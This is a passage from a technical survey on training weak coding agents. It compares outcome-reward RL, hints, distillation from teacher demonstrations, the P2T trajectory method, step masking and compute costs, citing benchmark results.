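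n ≥ (1 − ε)² / (η^(H − t) × Δ²)

where Δ² measures how different the two cases are just after step t, and ε is the total error the trainer will accept. The bound holds when the remaining difference, η^(H − t) × Δ², is no more than 1.

For example, suppose that at every step an agent on the right track has a 10% chance of leaving it, and an agent on the wrong track has a 10% chance of recovering. Then η is (1 − 2 × 0.1)², or 0.64. The minimum number of results for a step with ten more after it is about 87 times the minimum for the last step.

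Emadi also uses the formula to calculate how many steps back a given number of results can reach. When Δ² is 0.1, a million results can reach about 110 steps back if η is 0.9 and 32 if η is 0.7. A thousand results can reach only about 13 steps back if η is 0.7. More attempts from the same starting point help less than independent attempts would, because their outcomes are correlated. If the correlation is 0.1, any number of them is worth at most ten independent attempts.

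Recovery from errors therefore makes mixed groups more common but early mistakes harder to identify. This difficulty may not matter much in practice, because a mistake that an agent reliably repairs does little harm. The bound is more worrying when many unpredictable later events hide the effects of an important step.

### The cost of finding a good attempt

The results of Jia, Ren and their colleagues concern attempts that someone has already recorded. In outcome RL, a weak model has to generate its own. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, ask what this costs. They define the base model's coverage of good answers as

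C_cov = max π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)

where π* is the best policy that stays reasonably close to the base model π_ref, and the maximum is over all tasks x and answers y. This is roughly the number of answers one would have to draw from the base model before a good one appeared by chance. In the ten-step example, if only one sequence of steps works, it is about 165.

Foster and colleagues distinguish between the number of answers that need grading and the number that the model must generate. Clever exploration can keep the number of graded answers small even if coverage is poor. But they prove that, in the worst case, any algorithm that avoids grading a large share of all possible answers must generate roughly C_cov answers, up to a limit set by how closely the trained model must stay to the base model.

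The proof assumes a single good answer that the base model rarely writes. An algorithm can keep sampling from the base model until that answer appears, or it can search blindly through parameter settings, which takes time exponential in the number of parameters. The proof covers a simplified model in which training adjusts only a linear layer on top of fixed features. It supports the intuition that RL depends on what the base model can already do, but it doesn't precisely predict how a full neural network will behave.

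These results are compatible because they rest on different assumptions. Jia and colleagues assume that the data already contain the right actions in the right situations, and find that outcome labels are then nearly sufficient. Foster and colleagues ask how much a model must generate before a good answer appears. Emadi points out that Jia and colleagues' theorem does not apply to the critical horizon, because the coverage coefficient there grows exponentially with the number of steps. Coverage is the first problem for a weak coding model, because there is no credit to assign until one of its attempts succeeds.

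Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, also find that the answer depends on the problem. They give an algorithm for a learner that gathers its own attempts, which learns efficiently from outcomes when a relatively small set of situations and actions covers what any policy might do. But even a short task can be hard to learn from outcomes alone. In a two-step problem they construct, the number of attempts needed grows exponentially with d, the number of features that determine the reward. With step rewards, it grows only as d².

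### What a few worked examples change

In *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning*, Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues (2025) study a task simple enough to show exactly how demonstrations and outcome rewards can work together. The model receives d numbers, each +1 or −1, and has to give their product, known as the parity. Learning to give the product directly is very hard, but learning to multiply the numbers one at a time and write down each running product is easy.

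In one experiment, small transformers trained from scratch on a mixture of bare answers, which are outcome pairs, and worked examples that list every running product. With 50 numbers to multiply and worked examples making up a quarter of the data, a model that always chose the most likely next token was right only half the time after about ten million examples, no better than chance. When it sampled tokens instead, it wrote a correct worked solution about a quarter of the time. It had learned the procedure, but it usually gave a bare guess because most of its training examples were bare answers.

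GRPO then raised its accuracy to 100% within relatively few attempts, although the reward depended only on the final answer. The simplest version of the explanation uses rejection sampling. Suppose a share q of the model's answers are worked solutions, which are always right, and the rest are guesses, which are right half the time. If training keeps only the right answers, the share of worked solutions becomes

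q′ = 2q / (1 + q)

This doubles the odds of a worked solution in every round. Starting from 1%, the share of worked solutions rises to 2.0%, 3.9%, 7.5%, 14%, 24% and 39%. A worked solution becomes the model's default answer once its share passes one third, which takes six rounds.

Without any worked examples, the model would guess right half the time, and more than 99% of its groups of eight would contain both right and wrong answers. But it would produce no worked solutions for the reward to reinforce. With a few demonstrations, RL only has to make an existing procedure more common instead of discovering one. In a simplified version of the setting, Tsilivis and colleagues prove that this works efficiently as long as the share of worked examples doesn't shrink exponentially as d grows. Their proof uses a reward that checks the whole worked solution, which gives a stronger signal than checking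 only the final answer.

The model first has to learn something from the demonstrations. When RL started too early, the model sometimes failed to learn parity even though its answers got longer. On multiplication of seven-digit numbers, with worked examples in 10% of the data, the model did not learn the procedure in any of three runs, and RL could not make up for that.

Llama 3.2 3B, a pre-trained model, showed a similar pattern on school-level word problems. After it was fine-tuned on examples of which only 5% included the reasoning, RL quickly raised its accuracy to that of the best model fine-tuned with reasoning in every example. But Llama had probably seen many worked solutions during pre-training, so 5% understates how many demonstrations it had learned from.

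### Starting partway through a solution

Supporters of outcome rewards can reply that a model can reach its first success by starting from part of a known solution, without copying demonstrations. In the ten-step example, supplying the first five steps raises p from 0.6% to 7.8% and the share of mixed groups from 4.7% to 48%.

Theory supports starting attempts from partial solutions. *Reuse your FLOPs* (2026) gives an example in which ordinary RL earns a reward only by guessing a whole string of H choices correctly, which takes exponentially many attempts. Starting from the opening parts of a successful attempt removes this exponential growth. Under an extra assumption about the form of the best policy, Foster and colleagues prove that restarting from intermediate points can make the computation required depend on the coverage of individual tokens instead of whole answers.

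Qu and colleagues call their version Privileged On-Policy Exploration, or POPE. For each hard problem, they took a known solution, often written by a person, and looked for the shortest opening that let the model finish correctly at least once. If no opening worked, they used a random one shorter than a quarter of the solution. The model then trained on equal numbers of problems with and without these openings as hints. It was rewarded only for the final answer and never trained to write the hints.

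| Training on hard problems | Hard problems, one attempt | Hard problems, any of 16 attempts | AIME 2025, one attempt | HMMT 2025, one attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.57% | 7.42% | 48.13% | 29.06% |
| Outcome RL | 13.55% | 32.89% | 49.58% | 31.04% |
| POPE | 15.50% | 42.53% | 53.12% | 37.81% |
| SFT on full solutions | 2.00% | 12.37% | 33.89% | 24.50% |
| SFT on hints and the model's own correct continuations | 5.14% | 24.50% | 38.12% | 30.08% |

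POPE beat outcome RL on the hard problems by only two points with a single attempt, but by nearly ten when one success in 16 attempts is enough. It also scored higher on AIME and on HMMT, another mathematics competition. The training used no problems from either competition, so these results suggest that the hints taught the model more than the answers to particular problems. SFT on the full solutions lowered both competition scores, which Qu and colleagues attribute to the difference between human solutions and the way the model normally reasons.

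Hints helped most when the training set also included easy problems. With 1,000 easy problems added, the model trained with ordinary RL solved 2.24% of the hard problems in one attempt, while the model trained with POPE solved 13.98%. RL tends to improve a model on problems where it already earns rewards, and this can slow its progress on problems where it earns none. A developer who trains a weak coding model on bugs of very mixed difficulty might see the same slowdown.

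Qu and colleagues think practice with hints helps a model solve problems without them because the model often goes back over the hint while reasoning, and so learns to succeed from points it could also reach by itself. To test this, they told the model to continue without repeating or referring to the hint. It then solved more problems with hints but did worse without them, as they had expected.

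POPE has not been shown to work for software repair, where a hint could name the faulty file or provide the first few commands of a successful attempt. If the hint provided commands, the trainer would have to run them first so that the files reflected their effects. *Reinforcement Learning With Hints*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, notes that POPE needs problems with known solutions and can be expensive where these are hard to obtain. A past bug fix could supply the file name but usually not the commands. FrogNano's developers instead made success reachable by adjusting the tasks.

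### Whether a hint counts as process supervision

POPE is not process supervision if that term means a training signal attached to intermediate steps, because the model gets no score for following the hint and doesn't learn to reproduce the hint's tokens. SRL also starts the model partway through an expert's solution, but rewards it for matching the expert's next action.

But a hint still gives the model information about the process, because the model practises from a good beginning that someone else had to find. POPE's success is therefore evidence that a model can learn without copying demonstrations, but not that it can learn without being given any of the steps. The 13.55% from outcome RL is better evidence for that stronger claim.

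A trainer can also compute a score for each step directly from outcomes. Suppose an agent opens a file, and the trainer runs eight attempts from just before that step and eight from just after it. If one of the first eight attempts passes and five of the second eight pass, opening the file seems to have raised the chance of success by 50 percentage points. Jia and colleagues prove that the exact version of this score, called an advantage, can serve as a reward for each step without changing which policy is best. These scores are process supervision, even though they are computed only from passes and failures. For a weak model, all 16 attempts might fail, leaving the trainer with no estimate of the step's value. A stronger model could complete the attempts instead, but then the weak model would again depend on a teacher.

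Hints also help only if the model can use them. Qwen3-4B-Instruct follows instructions well and solved almost half the AIME problems before this training, so it was weak only on the hard set. Qu and colleagues expect that some problems will require knowledge the model lacks, and that it may have to train on the solutions to these. A coding model that can't write a valid command would be in much the same position, since a hint that names the right file wouldn't help the model open it.

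## What a weak model learns from demonstrations, and which ones are worth copying

A model that can't use a hint has to learn from complete demonstrations. But a student can copy its teacher's writing style without gaining the teacher's ability. For instance, it might learn to announce a careful diagnosis and a final test run while its patches get no better. Most direct experiments on what students learn from demonstrations are in mathematics, and the most detailed evidence from software repair dates from 2026.

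### Style and skill

In 2023, developers were fine-tuning small open models on ChatGPT's answers and announcing that these models nearly matched it. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace et al., 2023) tested that claim with models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters and up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's output, mostly from conversations people had posted online. The first results looked excellent, with crowdworkers judging about 70% of the imitation model's answers to be as good as ChatGPT's or better.

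However, benchmark scores did not improve in coding or anything else the team measured. On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, the 13-billion-parameter model fell from 20 to 15, while ChatGPT scored 31. The models had mainly learned ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the imitation model did too 81% of the time, up from 13% before training. GPT-4 rated 98% of the imitation model's answers as authoritative in tone, up from 57%, and crowdworkers who didn't know the subject could easily miss the errors.

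Imitating ChatGPT on a single task worked much better. Gudibande and colleagues had ChatGPT write 6,000 questions and answers in the style of Natural Questions, and training on these raised the 13-billion-parameter model's score to 27. They concluded that a model gets most of its abilities from pre-training, and that a modest amount of fine-tuning mostly helps it use them. It is therefore far easier for a model to imitate ChatGPT on one task than on everything ChatGPT can do.

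Coding demonstrations are closer to the narrow case, since they all show the same kind of work. They also include the work itself, whereas ChatGPT conversations are mostly finished answers and so resemble outcome pairs. A confident tone doesn't help a patch pass hidden tests. In *SWE-PreTrain*, a model starting from random weights fixed a few real bugs after copying agent sessions, so copying can teach at least some skill.

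### Long reasoning and small students

By 2025 the strongest open models reasoned at length before answering, and developers expected small models to benefit from copying them. *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners* (Li, Yue and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned ten student models on solutions to the same 7,500 mathematics problems, keeping only solutions that reached the right answer. One comparison varied the length of the reasoning, with teachers of about the same size, and another varied the size of the teacher. The table gives each Qwen2.5 student's average on five mathematics benchmarks.

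| Student's parameters | Long reasoning | Short reasoning | 72-billion teacher | 3-billion teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 14.8% | 19.5% | 16.9% | 20.4% |
| 1.5 billion | 27.0% | 34.2% | 32.2% | 33.0% |
| 3 billion | 40.3% | 43.4% | 39.7% | 39.4% |
| 7 billion | 48.9% | 47.2% | 48.9% | 42.3% |
| 14 billion | 59.2% | 54.3% | 52.9% | 49.9% |
| 32 billion | 73.0% | 59.3% | 59.5% | 53.0% |

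Students with up to 3 billion parameters did better with short reasoning, and larger ones did better with long reasoning. The four Llama students followed the same pattern. The evidence on teacher size is weaker. The smaller teacher was clearly better only for students of about a billion parameters or less. For the 1.5- and 3-billion-parameter students, the difference was under a point, which is weak evidence of a real difference because two of the five benchmarks have only 30 and 40 problems.

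Size may matter less than what the student already knows. A 1.5-billion-parameter model specialised in mathematics lost much less accuracy from training on long reasoning demonstrations than a general model of the same size. This fits the idea that a model's weakness is relative to the task. Li, Yue and colleagues also found that the tokens whose rankings changed most in training were mostly stylistic, such as "wait" and "But".

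Mixing the two kinds of data worked better than either alone. With one long solution for every four short ones, the 3-billion-parameter Qwen student averaged 45.9%, and a similar mix of solutions from large and small teachers gave 45.8%. The team thinks a mix stays closer to what the student would write by itself, which makes the difficult examples easier to learn from. But it may not suit every student. *Where Do Distilled Students Store Thinking?* (2026) cites other work in which small students got much worse after training on even a small amount of long reasoning. Models larger than 3 billion parameters can also get worse, since SRL's developers saw an eight-point drop in a 7-billion-parameter model after SFT on long solutions.

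The limit on what a weak coding agent can learn from demonstrations is unclear. Developers can't shorten a demonstrated repair as freely as a mathematical solution, because the agent has to read files and run tests before it knows enough to make the edit. SERA's 8-billion-parameter student reached 31.7% on SWE-bench Verified by copying a far larger teacher, so a large difference in size doesn't always prevent learning.

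### What happens when a demonstration is wrong

A demonstration can reach the wrong answer by sensible steps, or contain correct steps that don't follow from one another. In *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) compared how such flaws affect training. They took 4,618 correct mathematical solutions from a reasoning model, altered them in different ways, and trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct separately on each version. They scored each trained model by its average over four mathematics benchmarks.

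| Demonstrations | Average score |
|---|---|
| None (the student before training) | 56.7% |
| Correct and unaltered | 66.3% |
| Replaced by solutions with wrong final answers | 63.1% |
| 70% of digits replaced at random | 62.0% |
| All digits replaced at random | 2.7% |
| Words such as "wait" removed | 63.0% |
| All reasoning steps shuffled | 56.1% |
| All reasoning steps deleted, final solution kept | 49.5% |
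| All reasoning steps replaced with steps from other problems | 44.5% |

Wrong answers in the demonstrations lowered the student's score by only about three points. Shuffling the steps eliminated the benefit of training, and using steps taken from other problems left the student 12 points worse than before training, even though each step came from a correct solution.

The student trained on the shuffled version learned the style of the demonstrations but not the skill. More than 92% of its responses began with a word like "Wait" or "Alternatively", before there was anything to reconsider. The student trained without such words lost only 3.3 points, so it seems to have learned mainly from how each step responds to the one before, even without the words that usually signal this.

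Training on demonstrations with all the reasoning deleted left the student seven points below its starting score, even though the demonstrations still contained a correct solution and a step-by-step explanation. Li, Cao and colleagues take this as a sign that students need demonstrations that include dead ends and recoveries as well as correct work. SERA's student also did not improve when trained on commands and edits without the reasoning.

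The abstract's claim that content has minimal effect is too strong, since the student's performance collapsed when every digit was random. Differences of a few points are also uncertain, because removing a fifth of the "wait" words hurt slightly more than removing all of them. The student was already good at mathematics, solving 84.8% of one benchmark before training, so it could probably ignore faulty arithmetic that a weaker student might have learned.

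Demonstrations may also help less when a model rarely solves the problems before training. The team trained eight models on 17,000 demonstrations, and seven improved noticeably, though the gains varied. Llama-3.1-8B gained little on a set of olympiad problems, and before training it had solved under 10% of them even with eight tries at each.

### Teachers weaker than their students

If the reasoning in a demonstration matters more than its answer, a mediocre teacher might be good enough. *Incentivizing Strong Reasoning from Weak Supervision* tests this with teachers smaller than their students. The teachers had already learned to reason at length through RL, while the students had no such training. Each student copied either all of its teacher's solutions or only the correct ones. The reported results are averages over four mathematics benchmarks and one benchmark of graduate-level science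 questions.

| Student | Teacher | Before training | All solutions | Correct solutions only | Outcome RL instead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.5 billion | 30.7% | 31.8% | 41.7% | 49.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 1.5 billion | 30.7% | 45.6% | 50.8% | 49.3% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 1.5 billion | 38.9% | 45.4% | 50.9% | 59.6% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 7 billion | 38.9% | 56.4% | 58.4% | 59.6% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 14 billion | 38.9% | 58.7% | 59.8% | 59.6% |

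The 1.5-billion-parameter teacher averaged 30.9%, about the same as the 7-billion-parameter student before training. By copying the teacher's correct solutions, the student reached 50.8%, slightly more than it did with RL. The student apparently learned a way of working from the teacher that it could carry out better than the teacher could. The method is cheaper than RL on the student, but as with SERA, this comparison leaves out the cost of training the teacher.

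Keeping only correct solutions helped most when the teacher was weak. It added 9.9 points with the 0.5-billion-parameter teacher, 5.2 and 5.5 with the 1.5-billion one, 2.0 with the 7-billion one and 1.1 with the 14-billion one. A better teacher makes fewer mistakes for the filter to remove. All the students were stronger than the weak models that most need help, so the experiment is better evidence of how good a teacher must be than of what a weak student can learn.

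### Why a passing patch does not vouch for its steps

Software-repair projects usually choose their demonstrations by rejection sampling. In *From Patches to Trajectories*, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined the trajectories this method keeps, using two strong teachers, Qwen3-Coder-480B and GLM-5, on real bugs from the SWE-Gym collection. Between 7.6% and 9.3% of the passing trajectories had used all 100 steps without finishing normally, and their code happened to pass at the cutoff. Of the actions that viewed a file, 7 to 9% reopened something the agent had already seen, and the student copies these steps too.

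The filter also excluded the 65 to 70% of bugs for which the teachers never produced a passing patch, so the hardest tasks contributed nothing to training.

Every bug in the collection comes with the developer's patch, which this kind of filtering doesn't use. P2T (Patches-to-Trajectories), a method Ma, Chen and colleagues published in May 2026, uses the patch to guide and score the teacher's work while keeping the patch hidden from the teacher. A teacher that has seen the patch may go straight to the right line before finding any reason to look there, and a student that copies it will learn to draw conclusions without evidence.

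### Turning a patch into facts to discover

One example comes from moto, a Python library that imitates Amazon's cloud services for testing. A user asked for the rules of one security group (a set of firewall rules) and got the rules of every group. The code called `_get_param("Filter")`, which looked for a setting named exactly `Filter`. The request contained names like `Filter.1.Name` instead, so the call found nothing and the program skipped the filtering. The developer fixed this by changing one line, replacing that call with `_filters_from_querystring()`.

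P2T first has a language model, called the proposer, read the patch and list the facts about the code that a programmer would need to know for this fix to make sense. The proposer pairs each fact with an action that would reveal it. In the moto case, one fact is that a neighbouring method, `describe_security_groups`, already uses the correct function. An agent could find this by searching the same file.

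A second model, the critic, removes anything from the proposer's list that gives away the patch. In the first round, the proposer listed the fix as a fact. The critic rejected it and prompted the proposer to list instead the location of the bug, the correct pattern elsewhere in the code, and a plan that combined the two. The models repeat this until the list stops changing, which usually takes at most three rounds.

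The result is a graph whose arrows show which discoveries must come before others. The moto graph has ten facts and six milestones: a script that reproduces the bug, an analysis, a plan, the edit and two checks of the fix. Across 1,815 bugs, the median graph has 18 items, and two thirds of all items are facts that an agent can learn just by reading code.

To check that the graphs contain useful information, the team gave parts of them to the teachers. Qwen3-Coder-480B solved 29% of the tasks with only the bug report, 65% when it also had the facts, 84% with the reproduction script added, and 94% with the analysis and plan added as well. The last figure is unsurprising, since a full plan nearly describes the patch.

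### Choosing the shortest useful segment

P2T then builds a trajectory a few steps at a time. From the current point, the teacher writes two continuations of ten steps each, without seeing the patch or the graph. Another model, the curator, may rewrite one step in each to lead towards a fact the agent could discover next. The teacher then redoes the steps after the change, which gives up to four candidate continuations.

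Each step earns a progress score. Let Uₜ be the set of items the agent has established by step t, and let Aₜ₋₁ be the items that were available just before it, meaning that the agent had established everything they depend on. The score is

Progₜ = |Uₜ \ Uₜ₋₁| / max(|Aₜ₋₁|, 1)

which is the number of newly established items divided by the number available. If the step establishes an item that was not yet available, such as a plan with no analysis behind it, the score is 0. A segment's score is the sum over its steps. P2T picks the shortest segment that reaches a minimum score, or the highest-scoring one if none does. It keeps only the first half of that segment and repeats the process from there.

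In the moto example, the agent had reproduced the bug and found the faulty line by step 22, and four facts were available. The team reports these candidates:

| Candidate | Progress score | Length in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher examines the backend code | 0.25 | 4,700 |
| Teacher starts with the existing tests | 0.58 | 8,700 |
| Tests first, with one step rewritten | 0.70 | 5,400 |
| Backend first, with one step rewritten | 0.70 | 4,300 |

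The minimum was about 0.5, so P2T chose the last one. The curator had replaced an empty thought with a search for how the neighbouring method reads its filters, which established one of four available facts (0.25). The teacher then continued by itself, opening the definition of the correct function (one of five, or 0.20), finding the same pattern in other files (one of four, or 0.25), and making the one-line fix. In the original attempt, which lacked the search, the teacher spent its remaining steps changing the backend and broke an existing test.

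Two checks stop a rewritten step from leaking the answer. A program extracts every file name, function name and similar detail from the step and checks that each already appears in the agent's history. A language model then judges whether the step's claims follow from what the agent has seen. If either check fails, the segment scores 0, and the curator can't reword the step and try again. In the moto case, a step claiming that `_get_param` needs an exact name would have failed, because the agent hadn't yet read that function.

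The checks can't remove every trace of hindsight. Looking at the neighbouring method was reasonable, but the curator chose it over other reasonable ideas because they knew from the patch that it would help. A student can copy the general habit of checking similar code, but not the curator's knowledge of which check to make.

### What P2T added

Ma, Chen and colleagues trained two students, Qwen2.5-Coder 14B and 32B, and tested them in the OpenHands scaffold. The main baseline was SFT on trajectories whose patches passed. They also ran a control with a random sample of P2T's trajectories, equal in number to the baseline's. The table gives scores on SWE-bench Verified.

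| Student | Teacher | Passing trajectories | P2T, same number | P2T, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 billion | Qwen3-Coder-480B | 39.6% | 42.4% | 50.4% |
| 32 billion | GLM-5 | 38.4% | 39.2% | 49.0% |
| 14 billion | Qwen3-Coder-480B | 36.0% | 37.6% | 43.2% |
| 14 billion | GLM-5 | 34.8% | 36.6% | 42.8% |

Using all of its data and Qwen3-Coder as the teacher, P2T raised the 32-billion-parameter student's score by 10.8 points. The student's average cost per task fell from $0.92 to $0.78 because its attempts were shorter. The 14-billion-parameter student gained 7.2 points, and its cost also fell by $0.14. Gains on SWE-bench Lite were 7 to 8 points.

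The team credits the quality of each trajectory for the improvement, but with the same number of trajectories the gain was only 2.8 points. That is 14 tasks out of 500, with one attempt per task, so chance could account for much of it. The gains in the other three rows were smaller. The gains also may not come entirely from better steps, because the random sample included bugs the teacher couldn't solve unaided.

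Adding the rest of the trajectories produced the other eight points, which the team attributes to tasks the teacher would have failed on its own. Most of P2T's benefit therefore seems to come from turning hard bugs into usable training data. But the full set is roughly three times the size of the baseline's, so some of the eight points may come from having more data.

Sampling more from the teacher recovers some of the difference. The team gave the baseline four attempts at every bug and kept the shortest passing trajectory for each. This took 272 GPU-hours, compared with P2T's 226, and the student then scored 43.2%. Four attempts still solved only about a third of the bugs, whereas P2T could guide the teacher through many of the rest.

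Removing the checks against leaks lowered the 32-billion-parameter student's score from 50.4% to 43.2%. The 14-billion-parameter student lost 8.2 points and fell slightly below the ordinary baseline. Demonstrations that jump to the right answer without evidence can therefore cancel out the benefit of covering hard tasks. Choosing at random among equally effective segments, instead of taking the shortest, made trajectories 12.5% longer in tokens and lowered the score by only 1.6 points.

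On bugs that the teacher solved both with and without P2T, the average trajectory fell from 66.3 steps to 57 with P2T, a drop of 9.3 steps, or 14%. The team mistakenly reports this as 9.3%. The student's attempts were reportedly 10.3% shorter than the baseline student's, and its lower running costs support a reduction of about that size.

P2T needs a known patch and working tests for every task, and its developers tried it only with Qwen2.5-Coder students in one scaffold. They tried no student with fewer than 14 billion parameters, so it isn't known whether very small models would gain as much.

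### Copying only some of the steps

A developer can also keep a flawed trajectory and mask its bad steps by giving their tokens a weight of 0 in the SFT loss. The student still sees the masked steps in its context but isn't trained to write them, so it can learn how the teacher recovered from a mistake without learning to make the mistake. P2T tends to remove detours altogether, which gives the student less practice at recovering from its own.

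It is hard to decide which steps are bad. SWE-Lego, a training method from 2026, masks any step that leads to a tool error. In the comparison by Ma, Chen and colleagues, this scored 0.2 to 1.0 points higher on SWE-bench Verified than ordinary SFT on passing trajectories, and running costs barely changed. Errors are a poor sign of a bad step, because a script written to reproduce a crash is supposed to crash, and an agent can edit the wrong file without causing an error.

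*RSI-Prime* (Zheng, Ye and colleagues, 2026) judges decisions instead. A decision includes the analysis behind a choice, the choice itself and how the agent carries it out, and may span several messages. A language model judges all three parts three times, and the majority verdict is used. Training then masks all messages that are connected to a bad decision or belong to no decision.

Their agent trained other models instead of repairing software. It had ten hours on one GPU to improve a 4-billion-parameter model, and its score was that model's weighted average on six benchmarks. The agent ran on GLM-5.3, which the team fine-tuned on 350 long trajectories.

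| Training | Share of tokens copied | Score |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 36.6 |
| SFT on everything | 100% | 45.6 |
| Masking steps with tool errors | 89% | 45.1 |
| Copying only the most important steps | 77% | 43.2 |
| Masking bad decisions | 75% | 48.2 |

Masking tool errors again made little difference. Keeping only important steps did worse than copying everything, perhaps because a step can be important and still badly done. Decision-level masking did best, but it beat full SFT by only 2.6 points, and the results are noisy. On the writing benchmark, three runs of the untrained agent ranged from 25.8 to 52.6. GLM-5.3 is also a strong model, so the experiment doesn't show how a weak one would respond.

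Another option, which takes less compute, is to rank whole trajectories by how the agent worked. In *Quality, Not Just Outcome*, Li, Liu and colleagues (October 2026) published a score that needs no language model. It combines seven measurements from the log of an attempt, including whether the agent works with fewer files as it goes on, whether it does what it just said it would do, and whether it tries something different after an error. The score also favours a first successful edit between 20% and 50% of the way through. Two passing attempts at the same bug in Pygments, a Python library, show the kind of difference it detects. One took 36 steps, while the other took 73 and repeatedly had to interrupt stalled commands.

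The team applied the score to passing trajectories from CoderForge-Preview and fine-tuned Qwen3-Coder-30B on different selections of 1,024 trajectories. Before fine-tuning, the model scored 24.4% on SWE-bench Verified.

| Selection | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|
| Lowest scores | 21.8% |
| Shortest | 24.2% |
| Random | 24.8% |
| Highest scores | 27.6% |
| Chosen by GPT-4o | 28.4% |

All these demonstrations had passed their tests, but training on the lowest-ranked ones made the student slightly worse. Length alone doesn't explain the ranking, because the shortest trajectories did no better than random ones. GPT-4o chose slightly better demonstrations, but using it on the full collection would cost an estimated $18,600, compared with under a dollar for the score.

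The differences are again small, and the team trained each version only once. When they left out the measure of whether actions matched stated intentions, the highest-ranked trajectories gave 23.0%, worse than a random choice. This suggests the method is fragile. With a 7-billion-parameter student, they saw no stable difference between the selections. Careful selection may matter less for a weak student that is still learning the basic procedure, but random variation could also have hidden a real effect.

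### Whether the final patch still has to pass

P2T discards any trajectory whose patch fails the tests, but Shen and colleagues found that checking SERA's demonstrations added little. The two are compatible because a check on the final patch reveals little about the steps that led to it. Both projects also retain the hard tasks, SERA by keeping imperfect attempts and P2T by helping the teacher succeed. When P2T's developers held the number of trajectories fixed, they measured a gain of 2.8 points, about the size of the differences between filters that Shen and colleagues judged insignificant.

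How hard the task is for the teacher also matters. SERA's teacher recreates a change it has already made, so few of its tasks are beyond it, while the teachers in the P2T study failed most of theirs. A strong teacher's failed attempt at a manageable task may be mostly sound, but its attempt at a bug it never understood could contain long stretches of guessing. The mathematics results with weak teachers are consistent with this, since filtering for correct answers helped most where the teacher made the most mistakes.

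Neither project settles how much the tests contribute. Shen and colleagues compared patches without running tests, and Ma, Chen and colleagues never trained a student on the guided attempts that failed. Those attempts would have been the most useful comparison because they cover hard bugs and have grounded steps but lack a working patch.

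## When reinforcement learning starts to pay

Demonstrations bring most of their benefit early. In Shen and colleagues' SERA runs, going from 7,400 to 16,000 trajectories cost another $1,605 and added only 2.6 points on SWE-bench Verified, or about 1.6 points per $1,000. SkyRL-Agent trained the same base model with RL for $9,202. If that run also started at 24.4%, it gained about 15 points, which is again about 1.6 points per $1,000.

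The match is partly a coincidence, since the two projects used different tasks and nobody has run SkyRL-Agent's training on a SERA student. But it suggests switching to RL when the next $1,000 of it would raise the score more than the next $1,000 of demonstrations. When that happens depends on how often the model already succeeds, because outcome RL learns only from tasks that the model sometimes passes and sometimes fails.

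### Distillation against RL on the same model

The best-known comparison comes from *DeepSeek-R1*. DeepSeek trained two versions of Qwen2.5-32B, an open base model. One was trained with more than 10,000 steps of outcome RL on mathematics, coding and science questions. The other was trained with SFT on about 800,000 examples, most of them written by DeepSeek's much larger models. On LiveCodeBench, a set of competitive programming problems, the SFT version scored 57.2% and the RL version 40.2%. On the AIME 2024 mathematics competition, they scored 72.6% and 47.0%.

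Like SERA's cost ratios, this comparison leaves out the cost of the teacher. DeepSeek put the cost of post-training R1 and R1-Zero at about $294,000, on top of the much larger cost of pre-training their 671-billion-parameter base model. Both versions in the experiment also start from a base model, so it can't show whether RL is worthwhile after distillation.

*Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) compares two ways to continue training an 8-billion-parameter model that had already copied a teacher's solutions. One is outcome RL, and the other is on-policy distillation, in which a teacher scores each token of the student's own attempts. The results for programming and AIME 2025 were similar to the AIME 2024 results given earlier.

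| Training | LiveCodeBench | AIME 2025, one attempt | AIME 2025, any of 64 attempts | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on a teacher's examples | 42.0% | 42.8% | 83.3% | not reported |
| The same, then outcome RL | 52.9% | 55.5% | 83.3% | 17,920 |
| The same, then on-policy distillation | 60.3% | 65.5% | 86.7% | 1,800 |

On LiveCodeBench, RL added 0.6 points per 1,000 GPU-hours and distillation added 10.2. The team also points out that distillation increased the share of problems the student could solve in 64 attempts, whereas RL did not. That difference is one question, 25 versus 26 of the competition's 30. The GPU-hours again exclude those spent training the teacher, which had been through RL.

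### The comparison at equal computing cost

A newer study casts doubt on the tenfold saving. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Unpacking the Compute Efficiency of Strong-to-Weak OPD against GRPO*, counted the arithmetic operations each method needs. If the student has Nₛ parameters, GRPO takes about 10Nₛ operations per token: 2Nₛ to generate it, 2Nₛ to recompute its probability and 6Nₛ to update the model. On-policy distillation adds 2Nₜ for a teacher with Nₜ parameters to process the token. For a student with 1.7 billion parameters, GRPO takes about 17 billion operations per token, while on-policy distillation takes about 33 billion with an 8-billion-parameter teacher and 81 billion with a 32-billion-parameter teacher.

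Distillation can still use less compute overall if it needs far fewer tokens, but in these experiments it usually didn't. With the same prompts and eight attempts at each, GRPO reached higher accuracy than distillation from an outside teacher for the same number of operations, in both mathematics and code. On programming problems, a 4-billion-parameter student scored 46.4% after 0.6 × 10¹⁸ operations of GRPO, while the same student distilled from an 8-billion-parameter teacher peaked at 36.7% after 45.7 × 10¹⁸. Students distilled from outside teachers also wrote longer and longer answers, which increased the compute needed for each further step.

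The result is most surprising for problems that the student almost never solves. Liu and colleagues grouped mathematics problems by how often the student and a teacher solved them in 32 tries. One group contained problems that the student always failed and the teacher solved more than 60% of the time. GRPO's final score there was higher than the best score of any distillation run, even though a teacher should be most useful on such problems.

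Qu and colleagues found that a long run of failures doesn't rule out occasional successes, which may be part of the explanation. A student with a 2% chance of solving a problem will fail 32 attempts in a row more than half the time. A coding agent that can't write a valid command would never succeed.

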